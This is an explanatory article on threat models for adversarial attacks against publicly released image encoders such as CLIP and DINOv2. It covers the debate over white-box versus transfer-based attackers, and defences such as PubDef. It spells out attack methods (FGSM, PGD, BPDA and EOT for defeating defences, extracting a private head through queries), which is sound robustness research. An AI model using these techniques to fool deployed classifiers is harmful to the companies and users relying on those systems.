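# Threat models for white-box adversarial attacks on publicly released pretrained encoders

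## Encoders, downstream models and what an attacker may know

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers that other programs can use. Researchers call the list a feature vector or an embedding, and often call the encoder a backbone. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which a small version of the image encoder DINOv2 reduces to 384. Similar pictures tend to produce similar lists, so a company that wants to sort photographs of crops can download an encoder and train only a small network, called the head, that takes the 384 numbers as input. The encoder and head together form a downstream model.

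Anyone else can download the same encoder, including an attacker who wants to fool the company's system. Even without access to the company's servers, the attacker may have nearly all of the system's parameters. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, and therefore about how much knowledge attackers should be assumed to have in a robustness test.

### From encoder to downstream model

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, write the arrangement as two functions, one inside the other. The encoder f maps an input x to an embedding f(x). The company has N labelled examples of its own task, pairs of an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ, and looks for the head h that minimises the average loss

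(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(h(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. Only h changes during this training. When a customer later sends an input x, the service returns h(f(x)).

Developers train an encoder once and everybody else reuses it, mainly because training is expensive. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) describes training runs on hundreds of graphics processors with data from the whole web, which few organisations can afford. Those few then share their encoders on platforms such as Hugging Face. In June 2023, a handful of the ten most popular models there for one kind of image classification had far more downloads than the rest. An attacker therefore has a good chance of guessing which encoder a target uses. Some suppliers instead rent out an encoder through a programming interface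 and keep the weights private, so the attacker cannot compute gradients directly.

Three released image encoders appear often in this literature. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs so that an image and its description land close together in the same feature space. A user can put a linear head on CLIP's image features (linear probing), or classify images without a trained head by writing a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, embedding the phrases, and picking the one nearest to the image. In this zero-shot use, only the wording of the phrases is private. DINOv2, from Meta, learned from images without text, partly by training a student network to match a teacher network's output. SigLIP, which like CLIP relates images to text, supplies the image features in PaliGemma, a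 model that answers questions about pictures. The language model that processes these features is much larger than the encoder, so a "head" is not always small.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, list the tasks people use such encoders for: classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object), depth estimation, image retrieval, captioning and question answering. They say that practitioners rarely pretrain their own encoder and commonly fine-tune a released one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude across the machine-learning pipeline, gives publicly downloaded pretrained models as an example of models that an attacker knows completely.

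In fine-tuning, the company continues training the encoder itself on its own data. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, keeps the downloaded weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices beside them. With either method, the deployed encoder differs from the file the attacker can download, whereas a frozen encoder is identical to it.

### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

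An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err. In *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. Both are carried out on a finished model in use and leave it unchanged. They differ from poisoning and backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model (NIST, 2025).

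The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change δ that the attacker may add to x. Under the L∞ norm, every pixel value may change at once, but none by more than ε. Pulfer and colleagues, for instance, let each pixel value change by up to 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

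Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes suffice. Suppose the model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by εmn. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and the 150,528 values of the photograph above, the shift is about 10.5. No single pixel changes visibly, but the small changes add up across all the values. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

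The argument leads straight to an attack. Let L(x, y) be the model's loss on input x with right answer y, and let ∇ₓL be its gradient with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel value how fast the loss rises when that value rises. If one treats the loss as linear near x, the best change under an L∞ budget moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

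The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and raised one convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%.

A single long step trusts the linear picture too far, because the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one, a refinement that gave better results than FGSM, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack under the name of projected gradient descent, PGD:

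xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any result outside the budget back to the nearest point within it. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the run from several such points. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack 100,000 times for each of a few images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack that uses only gradients will do much better. Their experiments used small images, however, and there may be isolated points with higher loss that no gradient leads to.

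Both attacks need the gradient of the whole model, from output back to pixels. For a downstream model h(f(x)) the chain rule splits it in two:

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · u.

J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian, the table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel value, and ᵀ marks its transpose. The vector u shows how fast the loss rises with each feature, and it depends on the head and on the right answer. An attacker who has the encoder's weights can compute J(x)ᵀ times any vector, but without the head the attacker does not know u. In the small DINOv2 model, u has 384 entries and the encoder has about 21 million parameters. A linear head for ten classes has 3,850 parameters, less than 0.02% of the total, but they determine which of the directions open to the attacker in feature space leads to a wrong answer.

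### What the attacker may know

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe an attacker's knowledge by four entries: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Their white-box attacker has all four. For a model built on a public encoder the fourth entry is too coarse, since the parameters come from two places and only some of them are secret. A finer list has seven items:

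- the released encoder's weights, together with the fact that the victim uses them;
- the weights after fine-tuning, if the company fine-tuned;
- the head;
- the training data for the task, or data like it;
- the preprocessing, such as resizing, cropping and the scaling of pixel values;
- any defence;
- query access, meaning the chance to send inputs to the victim and see what comes back.

Preprocessing can determine whether an attack succeeds. Pulfer and colleagues concede that resizing or flipping the image can undo their perturbations. Query access also varies. Suya and colleagues distinguish services that return only the winning label from those that also return confidence scores for the top few classes or for all of them. The 2026 survey of colluding attackers classifies access by whether the attacker can make no queries, one, a fixed number, or an unlimited number.

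In machine-learning papers, an attack is called "adaptive" if its designer knew the defence. Security researchers take that knowledge for granted, according to the same 2026 survey, which therefore uses a separate word, "naïve", for an attacker without it.

| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released encoder's weights | Yes | Yes | Not as the victim's; may hold public encoders as stand-ins |
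| Fine-tuned weights, if any | Yes | No | No |
| Head | Yes | No | No |
| Task's training data | Usually | Varies; often similar data | Varies; often similar data |
| Preprocessing | Yes | Often guessed from the encoder's published default | Guessed |
| Defence | Yes | Varies | Usually not |
| Query access | Not needed; runs a copy | Optional | Optional, but necessary unless the attack relies on transfer |

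The term "grey-box", used in the table's middle column, predates this problem. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, applies it to any partial knowledge, and its first example is an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. The table's grey-box attacker has millions of the victim's parameters, or at least the values from which fine-tuning started, but lacks the rest. Papers on encoders use several other names for this position. "Black-box" also has more than one meaning. Demontis and colleagues do not allow their black-box attacker to query the victim, while much of the work that Suya and colleagues survey relies on queries.

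A network's measured robustness depends on what the attacker knows. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and measured its robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that it still classified correctly under attack. The same network scored 46% against white-box attacks and more than 64% against weaker black-box attacks. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs the model originally classified correctly that it misclassifies under attack.

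### The first-order rule for transfer

An attacker who cannot compute the victim model's gradient can use the gradient of another model, called a surrogate, to craft an adversarial input and send it to the victim. The attack has transferred if the victim also makes an error on that input. A grey-box attacker can build a surrogate by training a substitute head on the victim's encoder, while a black-box attacker may have to train or download an entire model.

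Demontis and colleagues, in work that USENIX accepted for its 2019 conference, derived a simple estimate of what a transferred attack achieves. Write g_v for the gradient of the victim's loss at the input x, and g_s for the surrogate's. For a small change δ the victim's loss rises by approximately the inner product δ · g_v. The attacker does not know g_v and does the best thing for the surrogate, which under an L2 budget is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient:

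δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖.

Putting this δ into the victim's estimate gives

rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε · (g_s · g_v) / ‖g_s‖ = ε · ‖g_v‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has g_s = g_v, so the cosine is 1 and the rise is ε‖g_v‖. The length of the surrogate's gradient has dropped out, and only its direction counts.

If the victim's loss gradient has length 4 and the attacker's budget is 0.5, a white-box step raises the loss by about 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. If the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's is 0.3, a step computed on the surrogate raises the victim's loss by about 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. To reach 2.0 with that step, the attacker would need a budget about 3.3 times as large, assuming the linear estimate still held at that distance. Under the same estimate, a cosine of zero leaves the victim's loss unchanged, and a negative cosine lowers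 it.

Under an L∞ budget, the effect of a transferred step similarly depends on how well the signs of g_s and g_v agree, rather than on the angle between them. The attacker moves each pixel value by ε according to the sign of g_s. This raises the victim's loss where g_v has the same sign and lowers it elsewhere, in proportion to the size of each entry in g_v. If the signs agree on entries that make up 65% of the total absolute value of g_v, the transferred step achieves 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 of the white-box rise.

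To test the rule, Demontis and colleagues trained victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten eights and nines. The surrogates were support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks. The victims were models of the same kinds and random forests, which have no gradients and so could not serve as surrogates. Where gradients could be computed for both models, a higher cosine between them went with more similar perturbations and with a higher ratio of the victim's error under the transferred attack to its error under the white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant, and a second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings. The models were small and the tasks had only two classes. The largest neural network had two hidden layers of 200 units, so the experiments give little evidence of how well the estimate fits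 an encoder with hundreds of millions of parameters.

The derivation treats the loss as linear, which is reasonable for a small ε or a smooth model. Mądry and colleagues found that effective perturbations align less with the initial gradient as ε grows, and that some point against it. For PGD, the rule therefore applies to each step separately, with a new cosine each time, and the cosine at the clean image may be a poor guide to where the attack ends. Transferred attacks sometimes beat white-box ones, which the linear estimate rules out. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother surrogates, where an attack is less likely to get stuck at a poor local maximum. A rise in loss also may not be enough to change the victim's answer. If the victim is so confident that the loss must rise by 1.0 first, the white-box step in the example succeeds and the transferred one fails, even though it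 raises the loss 30% as much.

When a downstream model keeps the encoder frozen, the chain rule gives the victim's gradient as J(x)ᵀu_v, where J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian and u_v is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the encoder's output. A surrogate that puts a substitute head on the same encoder has the gradient J(x)ᵀu_s. The cosine between the two gradients then depends on how well u_s matches u_v after J(x)ᵀ stretches some directions and shrinks others. Fine-tuning the encoder or using a different one also changes J(x).

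## The view that the attacker should be assumed to know everything

Many researchers hold that every defence should be tested against a white-box attacker, who can use the victim model's own gradient and doesn't need a surrogate. They hold this even for cases where nobody outside the company has the head attached to the encoder. They took the idea of assuming such an attacker from cryptography, and a long run of failed defences has strengthened their case.

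### Kerckhoffs's principle and the search for a key

In an 1883 article on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule, now named after him, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Armies lose cipher machines, and officers change sides. An army that relies on the key can choose a new key the same day, but if security depends on the design, one loss compromises every machine in service.

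*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, applies the rule to neural networks. It argues that defenders cannot reasonably expect the defence algorithm to stay secret, even if attackers have only black-box access to the model. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover it.

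A model built on a public encoder has few parts that could serve as a secret key. The released weights are already public. The fine-tuned weights are secret, but if they leak, the company must fine-tune again and replace every copy on its servers and its customers' devices. Repairs that avoid retraining may not hold. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature on language models and found no simple, robust way to patch a vulnerability. An attacker may also be able to recover secret weights by querying the model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) likens this to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker chooses messages, has them encrypted and studies the results. Cryptographers design ciphers to resist such attacks, but the designers of neural networks aim mainly for accuracy.

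The head seems a better candidate for secrecy, because it is usually small and takes little compute to retrain. But if the company retrains it for the same task on the same data after a leak, the new head will probably draw nearly the same boundaries between classes, and adversarial examples made for the leaked head will mostly still work. An attacker may also be able to extract the head. Suppose the company puts a linear head on the small DINOv2 model, keeps the encoder frozen and returns exact class scores. The attacker can compute the 384 features of any image. Each class score is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant, so there are 385 unknowns per class, and the scores for 385 images with sufficiently varied features determine the whole head. Extraction is harder if the company returns rounded scores, and harder still if it returns only labels.

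Some researchers have tried to build a secret key into the system. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed making the classifier and defence algorithm public while using a transformation that depends on a secret key. They concentrated on grey-box attackers, who lack the key, and did not address white-box ones. *Sitatapatra* (2019) embeds polynomial functions as keys in convolutional networks, so that adversarial examples made for one network should fail on a network with another key. Its stated aim is only to protect against low-effort attacks at scale, and it describes giving each unit of a mass-market product its own key as impractical.

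### Defences that fell to better attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprive attackers of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat model each paper had set.

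One of the six was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defence's designers used an attack made for discrete inputs and reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used the true encoding in the forward pass but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, which reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

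They called the technique backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It becomes simpler still when the defence is a preprocessing step g that returns nearly the same image, as JPEG compression does. The attacker treats g as if it changed nothing and, for a classifier F, uses

∇ₓF(g(x)) ≈ ∇F(z) at z = g(x).

An attacker facing a randomised defence averages the gradient over many random draws, because the gradient from a single draw may point in a direction that fails on the next one. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

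Adversarial training, in which Mądry and colleagues train a network on adversarial examples, kept 47% robust accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found no gradient obfuscation in it. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under white-box attack, but BPDA cut this to 30%, less than adversarial training alone. The same paper had reported that adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access can do everything a less informed one can, so a white-box attack that leaves accuracy higher than a transferred attack does is probably not working properly.

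Later defences often failed too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, which dated from 2018 to 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed were ineffective.

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (May 2026), Du, Hill and Cai re-tested purification, which tries to clean an image before the classifier sees it. DiffPure, a well-known example, adds noise to the image and then removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. An exact gradient has to pass back through all those steps, and storing them takes a lot of memory, so DiffPure's designers used an approximation. Du, Hill and Cai saved only the intermediate images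 and the noise, and recomputed each step on the way back. This gave them the exact gradient with memory use that does not grow with the number of steps. They also averaged over 20 random purifications when attacking and 50 when judging the result.

| Defence on CIFAR-10, budget about 8/255 | Re-test | Earlier robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Athalye and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
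| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| A purifier with a discrete-step diffusion model | Du and colleagues | 54.69% | 35.29% |

Exact gradients explain only part of DiffPure's fall. DiffAttack, an earlier attack that used a substitute loss, had already cut the figure to 46.88% according to its own paper, although the figure was 61.57% when Du and colleagues re-ran the attack with their stricter checks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-evaluation that measured 45.83%. The original claim was far too high by any of these figures, but the purifier still kept a good deal of robustness. Another purifier in the same re-test, built on an energy-based model, kept only 6.08%.

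Some defences still work when the attacker knows how they operate. *Keep It Real* (2025) covers defences that compress an image and reconstruct it. One of them, Hyperprior, scored 78.84% against PGD with gradients taken through the defence, but only 0.98% when the attacker replaced those gradients with a neural network's approximation. Another reconstructs more realistic images, and its score fell only slightly under the same adapted attacks.

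An attacker who knows how a released encoder is defended still has to tune the attack. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) presents a defence for CLIP that edits the model and flags an input if a signal called the probe response passes a threshold. Robust accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% under an attack on the edited model that ignored the detector, and 27.2% when the attack also suppressed the probe response. Giving suppression ten times as much weight raised accuracy to 34.7%, because the attack then gave too little weight to causing an error.

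Researchers tend to re-test defences that they suspect, so these cases do not give the failure rate of defences in general. They also show little about the value of keeping the head secret. In most of them, the attacker had the classifier's weights in both tests, and the second attack differed in how well it dealt with the defence. The cases are therefore strong evidence for assuming that the attacker knows the defence, but weaker evidence for assuming that the attacker knows every weight.

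### Describing an attacker and bounding all attackers

"Test against a white-box attacker" can rest on either of two claims. One is descriptive: real attackers have, or will get, the victim's parameters. The other concerns a bound. Let R* be the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point within the budget ε. An attacker, whatever they know, has to send some input within that budget, and on this share of inputs none of them causes an error. So for any attacker A with the same budget,

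R_A ≥ R*,

where R_A is the model's robust accuracy against A. The inequality requires no assumption about who has the weights.

Public release bears only on the first claim. A frozen public encoder is literally white-box, but a private head is not, and neither, strictly, is an encoder that the company has fine-tuned. Pulfer and colleagues say they focus on white-box attacks because most foundation models are open, but they also note that an attack aimed at a particular task assumes knowledge of the head. R*, by contrast, is a property of the finished model h(f(x)). Publishing the encoder makes harmful inputs easier to find, but it doesn't create them or change R*.

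A company that answers "our head is secret" has therefore addressed what real attackers know, but not the bound on what a fully informed attacker could do. The opposite mistake is to argue that a public encoder makes the entire system white-box. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), a paper on defences for CLIP, assumes instead that the attacker has the public model but does not know about the defence. It calls this both the standard white-box setting and a realistic deployment scenario. Some real attackers may well fit this description, but the results do not bound what an informed attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues had already written in 2019 that there is "no justification" for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence.

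The bound has its own weakness, since nobody can normally compute R*. A tester runs particular attacks and counts the inputs that survive. Stronger attacks might have found more errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound on R* and does not necessarily limit what a real attacker can achieve. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a new defence on CIFAR-10 under the randomised-model version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The paper explicitly does not treat this figure as a worst-case lower bound, because its transfer tests suggest that stronger adaptive attacks could reduce it.

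White-box testers can narrow the gap by also running the weaker attackers' methods. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an input as robust only if it survives every attack tried. Suppose PGD fools a model on 50 of 100 images, and a transferred attack fools it on 40, including 5 that PGD missed. Robust accuracy is then 45%, rather than the 50% measured with PGD alone. The model's accuracy under either attack is at least 45%, but a new attack could reduce it further. Only a proof can establish a lower bound on R*. According to Carlini and colleagues, such proofs usually cover a specific set of inputs and often certify far less robustness than the best unproven defences appear to have.

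### How far the bound may be from real attacks

Even an exact bound may be of little use in predicting the attacks a company will face. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) argue in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most deployed systems because companies guard their parameters closely. They add that a company can limit black-box attacks by restricting the number of queries, which leaves transfer attacks as the main threat. PubDef, a defence designed for attackers who have only public substitute models, is based on a similar premise. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was more than 18 percentage points higher against transfer attacks than against white-box attacks.

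Preparing for the worst case also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Among the models that Fenaux and colleagues collected, defended ones averaged 87.72% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and undefended ones 94.02%. The two groups differ in other ways, so the defences may not account for the entire gap of 6.3 points. Still, a company that never meets a white-box attacker could be giving up accuracy for protection it does not need.

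Defenders of the white-box assumption can argue that estimates of what real attackers achieve are unstable, and Fenaux and colleagues' own data support this argument. Across nine attacks and 181 models, transferred attacks did more damage to defended victims if the attacker's surrogate was defended too. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, which could understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a company may gain by hiding whether it has a defence. But a company that had relied on the earlier benchmarks would have overrated its safety, and an attacker could have exposed the error by choosing another public model as the surrogate.

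Secrecy about the exact defence may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on one purifier and tested them on systems with other purifiers, without querying those systems or using their gradients. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The surrogate and victim shared the same classifier, so the experiment does not measure how much protection a company would get from hiding its classifier head.

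Another reply is that security is only one reason for testing. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a search for the worst input might find it. Finding such a failure in a car's vision system matters even if no attacker exists.

They grant that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much to accept in exchange for robustness. Athalye and colleagues do not require every threat model to include the weights, but the attacker must at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the model. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) similarly distinguishes secrecy as the main protection, which Kerckhoffs warned against, from secrecy as one measure among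 many. A company may therefore keep its model's head private and test against an attacker who lacks it, as long as that attacker knows how the company trained the head and can send it queries.

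## The view that real attackers have only public substitutes

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *PUBDEF* that the white-box attacker is unrealistic, and that assuming such an attacker is partly why usable defences are lacking. Adversarial training, the main defence against white-box attacks, greatly reduces accuracy on clean (unattacked) images. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, an undefended network classified 80.4% of clean images correctly, while the best adversarially trained network in their comparison classified only 63.0% correctly.

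Sitawarin and colleagues propose that companies start with ordinary security measures: keep the weights secret, return only the winning label, and watch for suspicious series of queries. These measures do not stop someone who downloads a similar model, makes an adversarial example on it and submits the result. Their defence, PubDef, is designed to resist only this attack. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume the attacker knows how the defence works, but they rely on the weights staying secret.

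### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning phishing detector was uncertain about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found decades-old evasion techniques.

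They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the hours people put in. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

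A deployed model is also rarely an attacker's only obstacle. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. The system doesn't reveal its decision immediately, so a spammer learns little from each attempt.

Researchers in neighbouring areas report much the same. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, write that there are very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to harm a production system. They say the usual explanation is that such attacks are rarely the easiest way to reach the adversary's goal. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, because outsiders can neither see nor query the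 model. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that black-box attacks do less well against commercial cloud services than in research papers, which claim success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

This evidence has gaps. Incident databases contain only what someone noticed and reported. The phishing pages came from cases where the detector was uncertain, so the sample might have missed pages where a strong gradient attack made the detector confidently wrong. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues conceded "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

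The evidence also counts against PubDef's own threat model, because an attacker who uses public substitutes still computes gradients, but on a different model. If real attackers never did this, a company would need neither adversarial training nor PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues have a better argument, which is that transfer from a downloaded model is among the gradient attacks that need the fewest resources, so attackers are likely to try it first if simpler tricks stop working. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

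### The game between attacker and defender

PubDef's attacker has full access to every public model trained for the victim's task. The attacker can submit adversarial inputs but cannot refine them through a long series of queries. The attacker also cannot train or fine-tune a network, either for lack of suitable data or because doing so would take more effort than the attack is worth.

With s public models and a attack algorithms, this attacker has s × a combinations to choose from. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which the attacker gains whatever accuracy the defender loses. In the simple version, the defender trains one model against each combination and picks among these models, possibly at random. Let Rᵢⱼ be the accuracy of the defender's model i against attack j, p the probabilities with which the defender picks each model, and q the attacker's probabilities for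 each attack. The accuracy that the defender can guarantee on average is

max over p of min over q of pᵀRq.

Suppose a defender has two models, each trained against a different one of two attacks. Each model scores 95% against the attack it trained on and 50% against the other. A defender who always uses the same model gets 50%, because the attacker picks the attack that model didn't train on. Choosing between the models at random with equal chances gives an average of 72.5% whichever attack the attacker picks. Sitawarin and colleagues computed the actual matrix of accuracies for four public CIFAR-10 models and the PGD attack, and the guaranteed accuracy was 73.0%.

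The defender does better with a single model that learns to resist all the attacks together. Call this model F, with weights θ, and let xᵢ be the image x after attack i. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

ℓ(F(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ), y),

where πᵢ is the weight on attack i, and the weights sum to 1. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images and the second rewards resistance to the attacks. With equal weights on the same four attacks, one model scored 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against them. The improvement comes at the price of a guarantee. In the simple game linear programming finds the best strategy for each side, but for a network with freely chosen weights there is no known efficient way to find an equilibrium, so PubDef relies on heuristics.

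The formula resembles adversarial training, except that PubDef's attacked images come from fixed public models, so the company can make them once in advance. Adversarial training has to attack the network again at every step because the network keeps changing. Sitawarin and colleagues put PubDef's total training time for 50 passes through the data at about half that of adversarial training.

### Choosing the public models to train against

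Training against every public model would take a lot of computation, so PubDef uses a few. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a public model had been trained mattered more than its architecture, so they sorted the models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training under the L∞ norm, adversarial training under the L2 norm, and training for robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. They start with any ordinary model and the most robust model from each of the other three groups. Then they test attacks from all the public models and replace a chosen model if another in its group produces more effective attacks. They replaced no models for CIFAR-10 and one each for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used only three groups for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 because they found too few public L2 models.

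Leaving out a group of models can greatly reduce accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy under the strongest transfer attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9% without the corruption-robust model, and to 60.1% without the L2 model. Using 8, 12 or 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

They also tried several ways of setting the weights πᵢ. Picking one attack at random for each training step worked about as well as any other method on the two CIFAR sets. On ImageNet, equal weights on all attacks gave 62.3% under the strongest attack, and weights that grew with each attack's current loss gave 63.0%.

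### How PubDef performed

For each dataset, the main test combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, for a total of 264 combinations. The table gives accuracy on clean images, followed by accuracy under the most damaging combination.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
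| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.5% / 62.3% |

PubDef beat adversarial training on both measures on every dataset, though it still lost more than five points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. It also resisted attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% against the strongest attack used in training and 88.6% against the strongest attack overall. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 70.6% to 63.0%. Attacking four public models at once did not help the attacker, as the best such attack left accuracy at 91.7%.

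Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks resemble one another, so a defence trained on a few of them works against most. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so two random perturbations would have a cosine similarity close to zero. Perturbations made on different models had an average similarity of 0.23 in the L∞ group and 0.24 in the L2 group. The explanation fits ordinary models less well, since their perturbations had a similarity of only 0.04.

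The scoring assumes an attacker who knows the defence and picks the best combination of model and algorithm, but it applies that one combination to every image. Athalye and colleagues would count an image as robust only if it survived all 264 combinations. This stricter count could only lower the robustness figures, but it would suit PubDef's threat model better because the attacker may submit more than one input.

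PubDef gives no protection against a white-box attacker, because its training never includes attacks on its own weights. PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues accept this and advise against using PubDef for models that run on customers' devices, where an attacker can recover the weights. They also concede that a well-funded attacker could probably collect data, train a private surrogate and use it to get past the defence.

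PubDef is also vulnerable to query attacks. With 1,000 queries, Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, cut PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. When Sitawarin and colleagues added random noise, an existing defence against query attacks, accuracy rose to 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for adversarial training. But the noise also reduced PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, so a company that cannot limit queries by other means would lose much of PubDef's advantage.

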